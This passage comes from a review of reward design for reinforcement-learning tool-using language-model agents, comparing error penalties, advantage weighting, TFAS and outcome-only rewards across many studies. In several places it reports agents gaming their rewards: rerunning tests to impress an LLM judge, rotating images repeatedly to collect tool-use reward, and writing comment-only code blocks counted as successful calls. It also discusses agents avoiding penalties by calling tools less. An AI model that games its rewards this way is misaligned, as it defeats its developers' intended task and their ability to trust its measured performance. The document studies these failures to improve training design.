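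With Qwen3.5-4B as the base model and a prompt that encouraged tool use, removing the coefficient lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 77.0% on one test set and from 78.6% to 73.5% on the other. The coefficient also cut the average number of calls per question from 1.05 to 0.74 and halved the length of the replies.

There is much less evidence for the error penalty itself. Zhou and colleagues compared training under their graded penalty with training under a coarser "sparse" one. The graded penalty gave smoother curves for the reward, the loss and the size of the updates, among other measures, but they report no accuracy for the sparse version and no run without a penalty. Some of the smoothness is also to be expected, because the graded penalty changes in smaller steps by definition.

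Their data on failed calls also don't isolate the effect of the penalty. On questions about tables, 88% of the model's calls succeeded before training, when it had only a prompt to guide it, and 97% succeeded afterward. The model was trained with the whole procedure, so any part of the reward could have produced that improvement. On figures with several panels, the success rate barely changed, from 49% to 51%, so about half the calls still failed despite the penalty.

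### What GRPO does to a weight

Because GRPO scores each attempt against the others in its group, a penalty has no fixed effect.

If four attempts are all correct but one is penalised 0.03 for a single execution failure, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.97, leaving the other terms aside. The mean is 0.9925 and the standard deviation is about 0.013, so the penalised attempt gets an advantage of (0.97 − 0.9925) / 0.013, or about −1.73. A wrong answer in a group with three correct ones gets exactly the same advantage. Raising the penalty from 0.03 to 0.30 would not change the advantage, because the distance from the mean and the standard deviation would both grow tenfold.

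If two of the four attempts give the wrong answer, the rewards are 1, 0.97, 0 and 0, and the standard deviation is about 0.49. The clean correct attempt gets +1.03 and the penalised one +0.97, so training reinforces both almost equally. The table shows these two groups and two others.

| Rewards | Advantage of each unpenalised correct attempt | Advantage of the penalised attempt | Advantage of each unpenalised wrong attempt |
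|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0.97 | +0.58 | −1.73 | |
| 1, 1, 0.97, 0 | +0.60 | +0.53 | −1.73 |
| 1, 0.97, 0, 0 | +1.03 | +0.97 | −1.00 |
| 0, 0, 0, −0.03 | | −1.73 | +0.58 |

(If the software divides by *G* − 1, −1.73 becomes −1.50 and the other figures shrink by the same factor.)

The 0.03 penalty determines which attempts get a positive advantage when all four are right or all four are wrong, but it has little effect when the group is mixed. With two wrong answers in the group, the penalty would have to exceed two thirds of a point to give a correct attempt with a tool error a negative advantage. When all four attempts are wrong, three get a positive advantage only because they contain no tool error. One of them may be a guess that the agent made without calling a tool.

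The relative sizes of the weights still matter. Suppose all four attempts are correct, and under the penalties above one is clean, one has a malformed turn, one has an execution failure and one has both. Their rewards are 1, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.95, and their advantages are +1.39, +0.28, −0.28 and −1.39. Training discourages the attempt with the execution failure and mildly reinforces the one with the malformed turn. Multiplying every penalty by ten would leave these advantages unchanged, but penalising malformed turns more heavily than execution failures would reverse the order of the two middle attempts.

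The effect also changes as the agent improves. If each attempt independently succeeds 50% of the time, all four succeed in about 6% of groups, but at 90% this rises to about 66%. A penalty that has little effect early in training can therefore become the main signal later, even if its weight stays the same.

Developers can restore some of the weight's effect by not dividing by the standard deviation. The penalised attempt in the all-correct group would then get −0.0225 for a penalty of 0.03 and −0.225 for a penalty of 0.30. Developers can also normalise the error signal separately from the outcome.

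### Scaling the advantage instead of the reward

Hu and colleagues avoid the rescaling by applying their weights after it has happened. The reward stays at 1 for success and 0 for failure. GRPO computes the advantage as usual, and their method then multiplies it by a weight for the attempt. A rule-based classifier first gives each turn one of seven labels:

| What happened in the turn | Starting weight |
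|---|---|
| The agent made a call when none was needed | 2.0 |
| The agent rightly made no call | 1.8 |
| The agent omitted a needed call | 1.5 |
| The turn passed all checks | 1.0 |
| The turn left the system in the wrong state | 1.0 |
| The state was right but the tool responses were not | 0.9 |
| The agent's run and the reference run had different sets of objects | 0.6 |

The weight of an attempt is the average of its turns' weights. If two turns passed and a third contained an unneeded call, the attempt's weight is (1.0 + 1.0 + 2.0) / 3 = 1.33. In a group where half the attempts failed, each failure has an advantage of −1 before weighting. A failed attempt with these three turns would get −1.33, so training would reduce its probability more than that of a failure with a weight of 1.

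The weights of the error labels adapt after each batch. The method first computes a target for each label:

$$\rho^* = \rho_0\,\bigl(1 + p\,(1 - \bar{r})\,c\bigr), \quad \text{limited to between } 0.5 \text{ and } 2$$

Here ρ₀ is the starting weight, *p* is the label's share of all recent labels, and *r̄* is the average reward of the attempts that contain it. The factor *c* rises with the number of times the label has appeared and reaches 1 at 32, so a handful of cases has little influence. The new weight is three quarters of the old one plus a quarter of the target. An error gains weight while it is common and seldom occurs in successful attempts, and gradually returns to its starting weight as it becomes rare. The unneeded call is an exception because it starts at the upper limit of 2.0, so its weight can never rise.

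Because every weight is positive, multiplying an advantage by one can't change its sign. A successful attempt's advantage always stays above zero, so training won't discourage the attempt over a trivial slip, the way it discouraged the one with a reward of 0.97. But a heavy label also enlarges positive advantages. If the attempt with the unneeded call had succeeded, its advantage would have gone from +1 to +1.33, and training would have reinforced it more than a success in which every turn passed.

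Attempts sometimes succeed despite labelled errors. In a separate training run that Hu and colleagues logged in detail, 54.1% of the attempts in the last twelve steps succeeded and 64.0% contained at least one error label, so at least 18% did both. Over that run, the total number of error labels per window fell by 36%, but the most heavily weighted category, unneeded calls, was the one that didn't improve, rising from 1,229 to 1,254. The run differed from their main one in several ways and had no unweighted counterpart, so it can't show whether the weighting was the cause.

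The method has no effect when every attempt in a group succeeds or every attempt fails, because the advantages are then zero. A subtracted penalty has its greatest effect in those same groups. For questions the agent never gets right, Hu and colleagues rely on another part of their method, which adds hints to the tool descriptions and error messages during training. They choose some of the hints based on the agent's recent errors.

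Their ablation suggests that the weights do little on their own. With a fixed set of hints, an agent scored 34.75% on 400 test tasks when all failures had the same weight and 35.50% when failures were weighted by error type, a difference of three tasks. When the hints adapted to the agent's errors, the weights raised the score from 34.50% to 40.25%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may explain part of the larger gain and could easily explain all of the smaller one.

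### Choices that matter besides size

A developer has to decide whether to penalise every error or apply a single penalty per attempt. A single penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid further errors after the first, but penalising every error can produce a large total from one misunderstanding. Zhou and colleagues compromise by applying the full penalty to the first error of each type and half the penalty to each later one. Three identical execution failures then add up to 0.60 before the multiplier, compared with 0.90 at the full rate and 0.30 for a single penalty. A cap on the total has the same drawback as a single penalty, but only for attempts that reach the cap.

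Counting errors also creates different incentives from measuring the fraction of calls that failed. Ignoring the blocked page, the census attempt had two errors in six calls, or 33%. If the agent had made six more trivial searches that worked, the fraction would have dropped to 17%, even though the calls that mattered were no better. Extra successful calls don't change a count, but a count grows with the length of the task, and an agent can lower it by calling its tools less. The averaging in *SEAL* behaves like a fraction. One unneeded call among turns that passed gives a weight of 1.5 in an attempt with two turns and 1.1 in an attempt with ten.

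If a single score covers the whole tool call, a model whose code parses but crashes gets no more credit than one whose code can't be parsed. Tool-R1, a 2025 method for training agents that act by writing Python, scores parsing and execution separately, so its reward reflects the difference.

Some developers penalise bad steps without rewarding good ones. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) train agents to fix software and work in a terminal. Besides the reward for solving the task, an attempt earns or loses credit for each stage of the work, such as reproducing a bug or writing the fix. A language model judges some of these stages, and the agent can learn to get a better score through unnecessary steps, such as rerunning the same test several times to look persistent. Wang and colleagues therefore added a check on every step that gives −1 for a listed bad habit and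 0 otherwise. If good steps earned a positive reward, the agent could earn more by adding steps.

A step's ordinary reward is an outcome reward of 1 for a successful attempt or −1 for a failed one, plus a stage reward if the stage was completed or minus it if the stage failed. The stage reward is 0.5 in successful attempts and 0.2 in failed ones. When the check flags a step, its reward drops to −1 unless it is already lower, so the deduction varies. If the stage was completed, the reward falls from 1.5 to −1 in a successful attempt and from −0.8 to −1 in a failed one. If both the attempt and the stage failed, the reward doesn't change. The check applies only when none of the attempts at a task succeeded or at least 75% did. Otherwise, a flagged step gets the outcome reward.

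Wang and colleagues also penalise only the step at fault. They compute a separate advantage for each step by comparing it with steps from the same stage in other attempts, so a useless command doesn't lower the advantage of the good steps around it, whereas it would in standard GRPO.

In a short training run on software tasks, the check raised the share of problems the agent solved in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing real software bugs, from 49.4% to 56.0%. Without the check, the agent also made 18.7% more tool calls, and the number of repeated commands rose 66.8% above that of the untrained model. With the check, the agent almost stopped repeating commands.

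This is the best evidence among these methods that a penalty changed the behaviour it targeted and improved results. But the penalised habits include repeating a command three times in a row, printing a constant, sleeping, and taking a turn without acting. A command that crashes is not on the list, so an agent can write broken code, read the error message and try again without a deduction.

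## The case for penalising errors

An outcome reward reinforces the three failed calls in the census attempt along with the good ones. Supporters of an error penalty add that a failed call can do harm even if the agent corrected the mistake and the call changed nothing outside the conversation. The call's text stays in the model's context for every later step and may make those steps worse.

An outcome reward alone doesn't always reduce errors, even though attempts with errors fail more often. In rStar2-Agent, errors fell for a while under an outcome reward and then levelled off. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, trained agents with an outcome reward in six settings. In all six, failures took up a larger share of the record after training than before, though in some the increase was tiny. For one vision model, the share of attempts containing an error rose from 1.4%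 to 12.6%.

An outcome reward also gives no signal when all the attempts in a group succeed or all fail, even if some contain far more errors than others.

### Failures that stay in the record

Most software leaves failures in the record unchanged. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) surveyed documentation and source code and found no inference engine (the program that runs the model) or gateway (the program that routes requests to it) that rewrites or annotates failed tool results. Some agent frameworks do add guidance. Google's, for example, has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times and prompts the model to reflect on what went wrong.

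Wang and colleagues measure the build-up with error token density, or ETD:

$$\text{ETD}(\tau) = \frac{|\tau_{\text{err}}|}{|\tau|}$$

Here |*τ*| is the number of tokens in the whole record, and |*τ*<sub>err</sub>| is the number in failed actions and their error messages. If the census record had 3,000 tokens, and the three failed calls and their messages made up 300 of them, its ETD would be 10%. The definition covers malformed calls, exceptions and rejected actions, and has no separate category for environment failures.

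ETD depends on the length of the error messages and of the agent's reasoning, as well as the number of errors. Longer error messages raise it, so a harness that keeps only the last line of each message, as ToRL's does, lowers it. An agent that reasons at greater length has a lower ETD for the same mistakes.

The main tests use ALFWorld, a text simulation of a house in which an agent does chores by typing commands. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, for up to 20 turns per task. It succeeded in 40.1% of attempts with an ETD of zero, 12% to 17% of attempts with some errors but an ETD below 40%, and 6.7% of attempts with an ETD of 40% or more.

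These figures alone don't show that errors cause failure. Harder tasks lead to more errors and more failures. Successful attempts also end early, while attempts that are going badly continue, leaving more time for errors.

### Adding and removing failures

To separate cause from association, Wang and colleagues stopped attempts a quarter or half of the way through and let the agent continue from the same point with different records. To one record they added one, two or three turns in which the agent tries an invalid action and receives an error message. To another they added the same number of neutral turns, matched for length. Neither addition changed the state of the house or the number of actions the agent had left. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with continuing from the original record.

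| Turns added | Failures, at a quarter | Neutral, at a quarter | Extra cost of failures | Failures, at half | Neutral, at half | Extra cost of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | 3.8 | −4.3 | −2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | 1.9 | −6.0 | −3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | 2.6 | −8.8 | −5.9 | 2.9 |

Failed turns therefore reduce performance by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral turns of the same length. Wang and colleagues repeated the quarter-way tests three times and got nearly the same results, but they used the same tasks each time, so the repeats don't show how much the effect would vary on other tasks.

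This is good evidence that the content of a failure does harm in ALFWorld, but the harm is modest. Adding neutral text instead of three failures causes about two thirds of the same loss. The additional loss from the failures' content doesn't grow steadily with the number of failures, as it would if each one did separate damage. It is also far smaller than the gap of more than 20 points between clean and error-ridden attempts in the ordinary runs, so most of that gap probably has other causes.

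The added failures also did not come from the agent's own attempts to solve the task, so their messages probably contained little that was useful to it. The TypeError in the ToRL trajectory, by contrast, led the model to the right answer. In an experiment, errors of that kind might be less harmful or even helpful.

Wang and colleagues also removed failures from records that already contained them. Removing the latest failure raised the success rate by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and removing the latest two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. The larger gain is hard to interpret because the second test included only records with at least two failures, so the two tests cover different attempts. An agent with two failures that early may be stuck repeating an invalid action, in which case removing them could break the loop. The researchers also didn't compare this with removing neutral text, so some of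 the gain may come from the shorter record.

If old failures do the harm, a developer could have the harness delete them instead of changing how the agent is trained. Rollback systems, which revise the record after a failure, already do something like this. But the agent often needs the error message to correct its next call, so the harness would have to keep each failure at least until the agent had recovered from it. An agent that makes fewer errors doesn't need a harness that manages old failures this way.

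### The same gap in other models

Wang and colleagues also compared attempts with and without errors for a range of models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three environments: ALFWorld; ReTool, which gives an agent Python for competition mathematics; and OpenThinkImg, which gives it image tools for answering questions about charts. Attempts with errors succeeded less often in all 15 combinations of model and environment. On ReTool, GPT-5 succeeded in 90.9% of attempts without errors and 61.5% of those with them.

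Some of these figures look wrong. On OpenThinkImg, Claude Sonnet 4 has success rates of 39.5% with errors and 60.5% without, and Gemini 3 Flash has 38.9% and 61.1%. Two separate success rates need not add up to 100%, but both pairs do exactly, so they look more like shares of a single total.

The overall success rates on OpenThinkImg are also odd. Claude's is 79.9%, higher than either of its two parts. That is possible because the overall figure includes attempts with no tool call and the split does not. But at least 55% of all attempts would have to have used no tool, even if every one of those was right. The overall rates on ALFWorld are consistent with their parts.

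In *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long tasks with many tools, most models did worse in attempts with errors. But across models, the frequency of errors did not correlate significantly with overall success.

### Training on the fraction of valid calls

Wang and colleagues then used a method they call Tool-Feedback Advantage Shaping (TFAS) to train agents to make fewer errors. It scores each attempt by the fraction of its calls that were valid and ran. The census attempt would score 3/6, or 0.5. An attempt with no calls scores 0.

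This is a reward for valid calls and not a deduction for errors, but GRPO compares attempts within a group, so an attempt with more failures still ends up below its cleaner rivals. The method computes one advantage from success and another from the valid fraction, each with its own mean and standard deviation, and mixes them:

$$A = (1 - \lambda)\,A_{\text{success}} + \lambda\,A_{\text{valid}}$$

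The weight *λ* was 0.5 for ReTool and OpenThinkImg and 0.17 for ALFWorld. Every token the model wrote in an attempt gets the same mixed advantage, so the method favours cleaner attempts but does not single out the failed calls.

Wang and colleagues compared TFAS with two alternatives, using models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. One alternative uses only an outcome reward. The other adds the valid fraction to that reward before GRPO computes a single advantage.

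| Setting | Success: outcome only | Success: added to reward | Success: TFAS | ETD: outcome only | ETD: added to reward | ETD: TFAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReTool, 4B | 50.4% | 52.5% | 54.7% | 1.8% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| ReTool, 8B | 55.1% | 56.2% | 58.4% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| OpenThinkImg, 4B | 44.3% | 46.5% | 49.3% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| OpenThinkImg, 8B | 49.2% | 49.5% | 52.9% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
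| ALFWorld, 4B | 17.8% | 20.9% | 24.3% | 23.7% | 36.1% | 10.1% |
| ALFWorld, 8B | 31.2% | 33.6% | 41.2% | 8.7% | 8.0% | 2.8% |

TFAS had the highest success rate and the lowest ETD in every setting. The ALFWorld results are the most reliable, because Wang and colleagues report three training runs for each version. The 8B model averaged 41.4% success with TFAS and 31.2% with the outcome reward, and the 95% confidence intervals are well separated.

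The other settings have no such intervals. The ReTool agents took the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems, so the 8B model's gain of 3.3 points means it solved one more problem.

The training was also short, between 8 and 40 updates. On ALFWorld, 23 updates with the outcome reward barely changed either model's score (17.8% against 17.9% for the smaller model and 31.2% against 31.4% for the larger). TFAS therefore beat a baseline that had yet to learn much. That may be a real advantage, since rewarding valid actions gives a weak agent something to learn from before it can finish many tasks. But longer training with the outcome reward might close some of the gap.

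### Why the place of the signal matters

The two versions that use the valid fraction start from the same measurements but differ in when GRPO rescales them. Suppose two of four attempts are correct. In one correct attempt and one incorrect attempt, all the calls are valid, and in each of the other two, 80% are. In the last column, the outcome and the valid fraction have equal weight in the reward.

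| Attempt | Valid calls | Success advantage | Validity advantage | TFAS, λ = 0.5 | Added to the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | +1 | +1 | +1.00 | +1.18 |
| Correct | 80% | +1 | −1 | 0.00 | +0.78 |
| Wrong | 100% | −1 | +1 | 0.00 | −0.78 |
| Wrong | 80% | −1 | −1 | −1.00 | −1.18 |

Adding the two signals first makes validity act like a subtracted penalty. It has little effect in a mixed group like this one, but when all four attempts are correct, it is the only signal that distinguishes them. Under TFAS, the validity part is +0.5 or −0.5 in both cases.

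The drawback of this steadiness is that, with *λ* at 0.5, a correct attempt with some failed calls and a wrong attempt with none both get an advantage of zero, so training treats them alike. With the weight of 0.17 used for ALFWorld, they would get +0.66 and −0.66. In a test of different weights on OpenThinkImg with the 4B model, 0.5 gave the best balance, and accuracy fell when the weight was too large.

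Separate rescaling also doesn't make the penalty depend on how many of an attempt's calls failed. If three of four attempts have only valid calls, the fourth gets the same validity advantage whether one in twenty of its calls failed or all of them did.

The scaling argument explains why the two versions behave differently, but not why adding the valid fraction to the reward increased ETD in three of the six settings. The largest increase was on ALFWorld with the 4B model, from 23.7% to 36.1%. With the valid fraction added, fewer attempts contained an error than under the outcome reward (66.7% against 84.2%), but failures took up more of the record in those attempts, about 54% on average compared with 28%.

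The same three settings also weaken Wang and colleagues' explanation for their gains. They point out that ranking the settings by how much TFAS cut ETD gives the same order as ranking them by how much it raised success. But when the valid fraction was part of the reward, success rose in all six settings, including the three in which ETD went up. Something other than lower ETD must have raised success in those three, and it may have helped under TFAS too.

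### Better calls or safer ones

Agents can make fewer errors because they are better at calling tools or because of avoidance, which means attempting fewer, easier or safer calls. Wang and colleagues don't report how many calls their agents made, in the main results or the appendix, so their study can't rule out avoidance.

The TFAS formula gives 0 to an attempt with no calls, so an agent can't score well by avoiding its tools, but it can score well by making a few easy calls. Unlike the formula, the code in the appendix divides the number of valid steps by the total number of steps, including those without a call. Its score for an attempt with no calls therefore depends on whether the software marks a step without a call as valid.

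The published rates for ALFWorld allow a closer look, because every step there is an action and every attempt therefore falls on one side or the other of the split between attempts with and without errors. Combining the overall success rate, the share of attempts with errors and the success rate of those attempts gives this breakdown per 100 attempts:

| Result | 4B, outcome only | 4B, TFAS | 8B, outcome only | 8B, TFAS |
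|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success without errors | 7.4 | 3.9 | 27.4 | 32.9 |
| Failure without errors | 8.4 | 32.0 | 54.3 | 51.3 |
| Success with errors | 10.4 | 20.4 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Failure with errors | 73.8 | 43.7 | 14.5 | 7.5 |

With TFAS, the 4B model had more than twice as many error-free attempts, but nearly all the extra ones failed, and its error-free successes fell by almost half. This would fit avoidance, where the agent takes valid actions, such as walking from room to room, but never finishes the chore. The model could also have learned to write valid commands without learning to plan. Its overall success rose only because it succeeded twice as often in attempts with errors. Failed actions also made up a smaller share of the record in those attempts, so it may have learned to get out of loops sooner.

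The 8B model does not show this pattern. It had more clean successes and slightly fewer clean failures, as one would expect if its actions had improved.

### Penalties in other training runs

Four other studies compare training with and without a penalty. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, train small models to solve mathematics problems with Python. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoTIR*, train a model to choose between a search engine and Python. The agents of Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CodeDance*, and of Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Programming Vision*, answer questions about images by writing code that crops, rotates or marks them. (Guo and colleagues call their system CodeVision.)

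| Study | Model size | What triggers the penalty | Test | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, first model | 1.5B | All the code in an attempt fails | AIME 2024, peak score | 37.9% | 43.1% |
| Li and colleagues, second model | 1.5B | All the code in an attempt fails | AIME 2024, peak score | 38.3% | 41.0% |
| Song and colleagues | 7B | The code in a turn fails | Average of seven visual tests | 67.5% | 68.1% |
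| Wei and colleagues | 7B | The agent uses the wrong kind of tool | MATH500 | 58.2% | 62.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | 7B | Surplus turns, badly aimed crops or needless rotations | V*, a visual search test | 71.2% | 83.7% |

Adding a penalty improved results in every comparison, though with only one figure per version and no confidence intervals. Only Li et al. and Song et al. penalise failed calls, but the largest gain came from penalising calls that run without error.

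Guo and colleagues reward their agent for using the tools that a task requires, and the agent learned to exploit this. In one case it turned a sideways image upright, then kept rotating it to get more reward and answered incorrectly. The penalties prevent this. They allow one extra turn for correcting a mistake and do not penalise a crash in itself. The ablation removes the penalties but keeps the reward for tool use, which may be why the agent trained without penalties scored below the untrained model's 74.6% on V*. A developer who rewards only the outcome does not need penalties to prevent this kind of exploitation, because the agent gets no reward for using tools.

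*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) describes a similar case. Its method rewards an agent for making the calls in a reference solution, so extra calls raise the chance of a match. Removing the penalty on surplus calls lowered the combined score on three benchmarks by about 9 points. The method is more lenient with errors, giving about a third of the credit for a call with the right name but the wrong arguments and about two thirds for a well-formed call that fails when run.

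Wei and colleagues penalise using the search engine on a mathematics problem or Python on a question that calls for looking up facts, even if the answer is right. A wrong choice scores −1 and a right one +1, but this score has a weight of 0.1 in the total reward, so a right choice earns only 0.2 more than a wrong one. Removing the penalty lowered scores on all five tests in the comparison, by 0.2 to 4.4 points. The rule would penalise a sensible solution to the census question that searches for the populations and uses Python to calculate the percentage. It does not penalise a script that crashes.

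Li and colleagues penalise only the worst cases. They deduct 0.1 when every piece of code in an attempt fails, to stop the agent from repeatedly writing broken scripts. An attempt avoids the penalty if even one block runs, so the census attempt would lose nothing.

Li and colleagues' two models start from different example solutions. One set was written with a general prompt to use Python, and the other with hints at particular points. Both models reached a higher peak accuracy with the penalty. Peak accuracy tends to overstate performance because it is the best score a run reaches on the test itself, but the first model also did better with the penalty through most of training. With a penalty of 0.5, accuracy jumped to 41.4% at one point and then dropped sharply. Li and colleagues conclude that a heavy penalty discourages useful experiments with code. That may be right, but the run with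 0.5 started from a different model, so the size of the penalty was not the only difference.

Li and colleagues also found that the share of attempts containing code rose during training in both models, from 86% to above 95% in the second, so neither agent responded to the penalty by giving up Python. But in the first model, which had the larger gain in accuracy, the share of code that ran without an error stayed near 78%. The penalty didn't noticeably reduce that model's rate of failed code. ToRL found no benefit from penalising code that wouldn't run.

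Song and colleagues give a turn with failed code a penalty of −0.5, and the turn before it a fifth of that, since the earlier turn may have led to the mistake. Their method rescales these penalties separately from the outcome and applies them only to the tokens of the turn concerned. This answers the objection that GRPO punishes the good steps of an attempt along with the bad. Without the turn-level penalty, the model's output lost its variety sooner in training. The penalty raised average accuracy by only 0.6 points.

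Song and colleagues also adjust the reward for successful calls to the difficulty of the question. If more than about 85% of the attempts at a question are correct, successful calls slightly lower the reward, to discourage needless ones. A simpler scheme, which rewarded every successful call in a correct attempt, led the model to write a code block containing only a comment that no code was needed, which the software counted as a success. An agent could use the same trick to raise its valid fraction under TFAS.

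Penalties for single steps also appear in the training of software agents. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) sets a penalty of 0.5 for a turn with a tool error and up to 0.5 for a turn that is too long, but caps their sum at 0.25. A tool error therefore adds no further penalty to a turn that already has the full length penalty. If an infrastructure failure interrupts the final evaluation, the attempt gets no score.

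The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) sets a much smaller penalty for calls that fail when run: 0.05, applied to the tokens of the failing step. An attempt with a malformed call scores −0.1 and skips the test that could have earned it 1, so the mistake can lower the score by as much as 1.1. An agent that stops before making a minimum number of tool calls also gets −0.1, which makes it harder to avoid errors by doing nothing.

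## The case for rewarding only the final result

Other researchers leave errors out of the reward. They accept that a failed call is a mistake but see mistakes as part of how an agent finds out what its tools can do. When the reward depends only on the final result, an agent can try an unfamiliar tool or an ambitious script without losing points for a crash it recovers from. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), who present a method for training customer-service agents in *MUA-RL*, worry that scoring a model on the format, names and success of its calls may discourage trial and error.

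A failed call also gives the model information. *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on solving competition mathematics with Python, includes an example from a problem about coins. The model called a function, `greedy`, that it had not defined in that script, and the interpreter returned a NameError. The model then wrote "Oops, the functions need to be defined in the same scope", added the definition and got the script to run, although its training examples were not written to teach this kind of repair. If the final answer is right, penalising the NameError in standard GRPO would weaken the reinforcement of the diagnosis and the repair as well as of the mistake.

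The remaining argument is that rewarding only the final result helps prevent reward hacking, in which a model gets a higher score without doing what the developers wanted. A model can't easily fake the answer to a mathematics problem, but it can satisfy each extra term in the reward without getting the answer right. Feng and colleagues give this as a reason for not rewarding code merely because it runs, and add that a simple reward encourages more varied solutions. Shang and colleagues also chose an outcome reward for rStar2-Agent to avoid reward hacking.

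How an agent can exploit an extra reward term depends on whether the term is a bonus or a penalty. If successful calls earn a bonus, the agent can make pointless calls to get it, as CodeDance's agent did with a code block containing only comments. A penalty-only term, such as the step check that Wang and colleagues use in Lean4AgenticRL, gives no reward for extra calls, but an agent can avoid a penalty for failed calls by making fewer calls.

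### An early test

ToRL provided one of the first comparisons of training with and without a penalty for code that wouldn't run. Li and colleagues tried the penalty because they had noticed that answers were more often right when their code ran. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, and they deducted 0.5 if the answer contained code that wouldn't run. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did no better with the penalty than without it.

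Li and colleagues hypothesise that the penalised model wrote overly simple code to avoid the penalty, which made it worse at solving problems. They don't report how long or complex its code was, or how often it used code at all.

The model may instead have written less code. A correct answer with broken code still scores 0.5, so it never ranks below a wrong answer. But when every answer in a group is wrong, the attempts without broken code score higher, including those with no code. A small model working on competition problems probably produces many such groups, especially early in training.

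Alternatively, the penalty may have been redundant. ToRL allows one call per answer by default, so a model whose code crashes can read the error message but can't run a corrected version. If the penalised run kept that limit, a crash already left the model without a calculation, and the outcome reward alone would discourage crashes. The default runs, which had no penalty, fit this explanation. The share of answers containing code rose from 40% to 80% in the first 100 training steps, and the share of code that ran also rose.

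The one-call limit makes ToRL a poor test of whether error messages help. When Li and colleagues allowed a second call, average accuracy rose by about 2 points, but the model could have used that call either to check a result or to repair a failure.

Training on the outcome alone did produce a strong model. ToRL's version with 7 billion parameters averaged 56.1% on five mathematics tests, compared with 47.4% for a released Qwen model of the same size that also used Python. (The table gives ToRL's average as 62.1%, which doesn't match the five scores beside it.)

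Some later results point the other way, though none repeats ToRL's experiment. In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, a deduction of 0.1 raised the peak accuracy of two other 1.5-billion-parameter models, but these had already learned from example solutions containing code. ToRL's models still had to discover that code was useful, and a penalty that makes experienced models more careful could discourage inexperienced ones from writing code at all. TFAS, the method of Wang and colleagues, beat an outcome reward on mathematics with larger models, but it rewards valid calls, whereas ToRL's penalty is a deduction from the reward.

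In *MENTOR* (2025), small models learn tool use from a larger one. Every version of the method that rewarded valid calls soon brought invalid calls close to zero, while error rates stayed unstable in the versions without that reward. Such a signal can therefore reduce errors, whereas ToRL measured whether it improved answers. Settling the question would require training the same base model with penalties of several sizes and recording its accuracy, call rate and code length each time.

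### Training on the outcome alone

ReTool uses the same rewards as ToRL's default, 1 and −1, but trains a much larger model, with 32 billion parameters. After 400 training steps, it solved 67.0% of the AIME 2024 problems. A version trained without Python solved 40.0% after more than 1,000 steps. By the end of training, nearly 98% of ReTool's answers contained code, and the code was almost five times as long as before.

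This is the opposite of the timid coding that Li and colleagues suspected in their penalised model. But Feng and colleagues didn't train a penalised version, so their results can't show whether a penalty would have kept the code short. Their comparison with the version that had no Python measures the effect of having the tool rather than the effect of the reward.

The results also don't show that ReTool made fewer errors. Feng and colleagues report how often the last block of code in an answer ran successfully, which it nearly always did in correct answers. They measure only the last block, so an answer whose code crashed four times and then ran would count as a pass.

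Zhao and colleagues apply the same idea to tasks in which an agent talks to a customer, played by a second language model, and changes records in a database. The reward is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. They say this lets the agent take any route through the conversation, which matters because the simulated customer's replies vary, and prevents it from earning reward just for getting the format or syntax of its calls right.

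Zhao and colleagues also simplified the outcome they rewarded. The training tasks, from a benchmark called TAU1-Bench, originally required the agent to tell the customer certain facts, such as how many items of clothing were in stock. The researchers dropped this requirement because they found that it hindered the model from learning correct tool calls, though they give no figures for the effect. An agent could therefore update the database correctly, leave the customer's question unanswered and still score 1. Outcome rewards can be exploited in this way when their definition of success omits part of the task.

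Their model with 32 billion parameters improved on all three sets of tasks in the related TAU2-Bench:

| Tasks | Before training | After learning from examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 50.2% | 58.2% | 67.3% |
| Airline | 23.5% | 31.1% | 45.4% |
| Telecom | 24.8% | 19.3% | 28.3% |

The telecom result is encouraging because the reinforcement learning used only retail and airline tasks. As with ReTool, however, there is no comparison with another reward.

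The middle column also matters, because in two of these projects the outcome reward didn't have to teach the model to write valid calls from scratch. Before reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues trained the model on about 2,000 example trajectories. When they skipped that stage, the model scored 19.3% on a separate test of multi-turn function calling, about the same as the untrained model's 19.6%. With both stages it scored 28.4%. Feng and colleagues also started with examples, and checked that the code in them followed a consistent format, while ToRL used no examples.

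During MUA-RL's training, agents made fewer calls to a calculator, a tool for writing down thoughts, and a tool for transferring the customer to a human. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as greater efficiency, which seems reasonable for the first two tools. But unless a transfer is the correct result, an agent scores 0 whether it hands over a task it can't do or carries on and fails, so the reward gives it no reason to ask for help.

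### Rewarding the form of code

Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared five rewards directly in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*. They trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on hard programming problems, using one reward at a time, and tested each model on five benchmarks. For each reward, the table summarises how the 20 resulting scores compare with the models' scores before this training.

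| Reward | What earns it | Higher | Same | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | The software can extract code from the reply | 6 | 3 | 11 |
| Syntax | The code parses | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| Similarity | The code resembles a reference solution | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Static checking | Pylint, a program that looks for defects without running the code, gives it a good score | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| Execution | The code passes tests | 12 | 1 | 7 |

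We would expect the weak result for format from GRPO's arithmetic, since nearly every attempt earns the same format reward once nearly every reply contains code that the software can extract.

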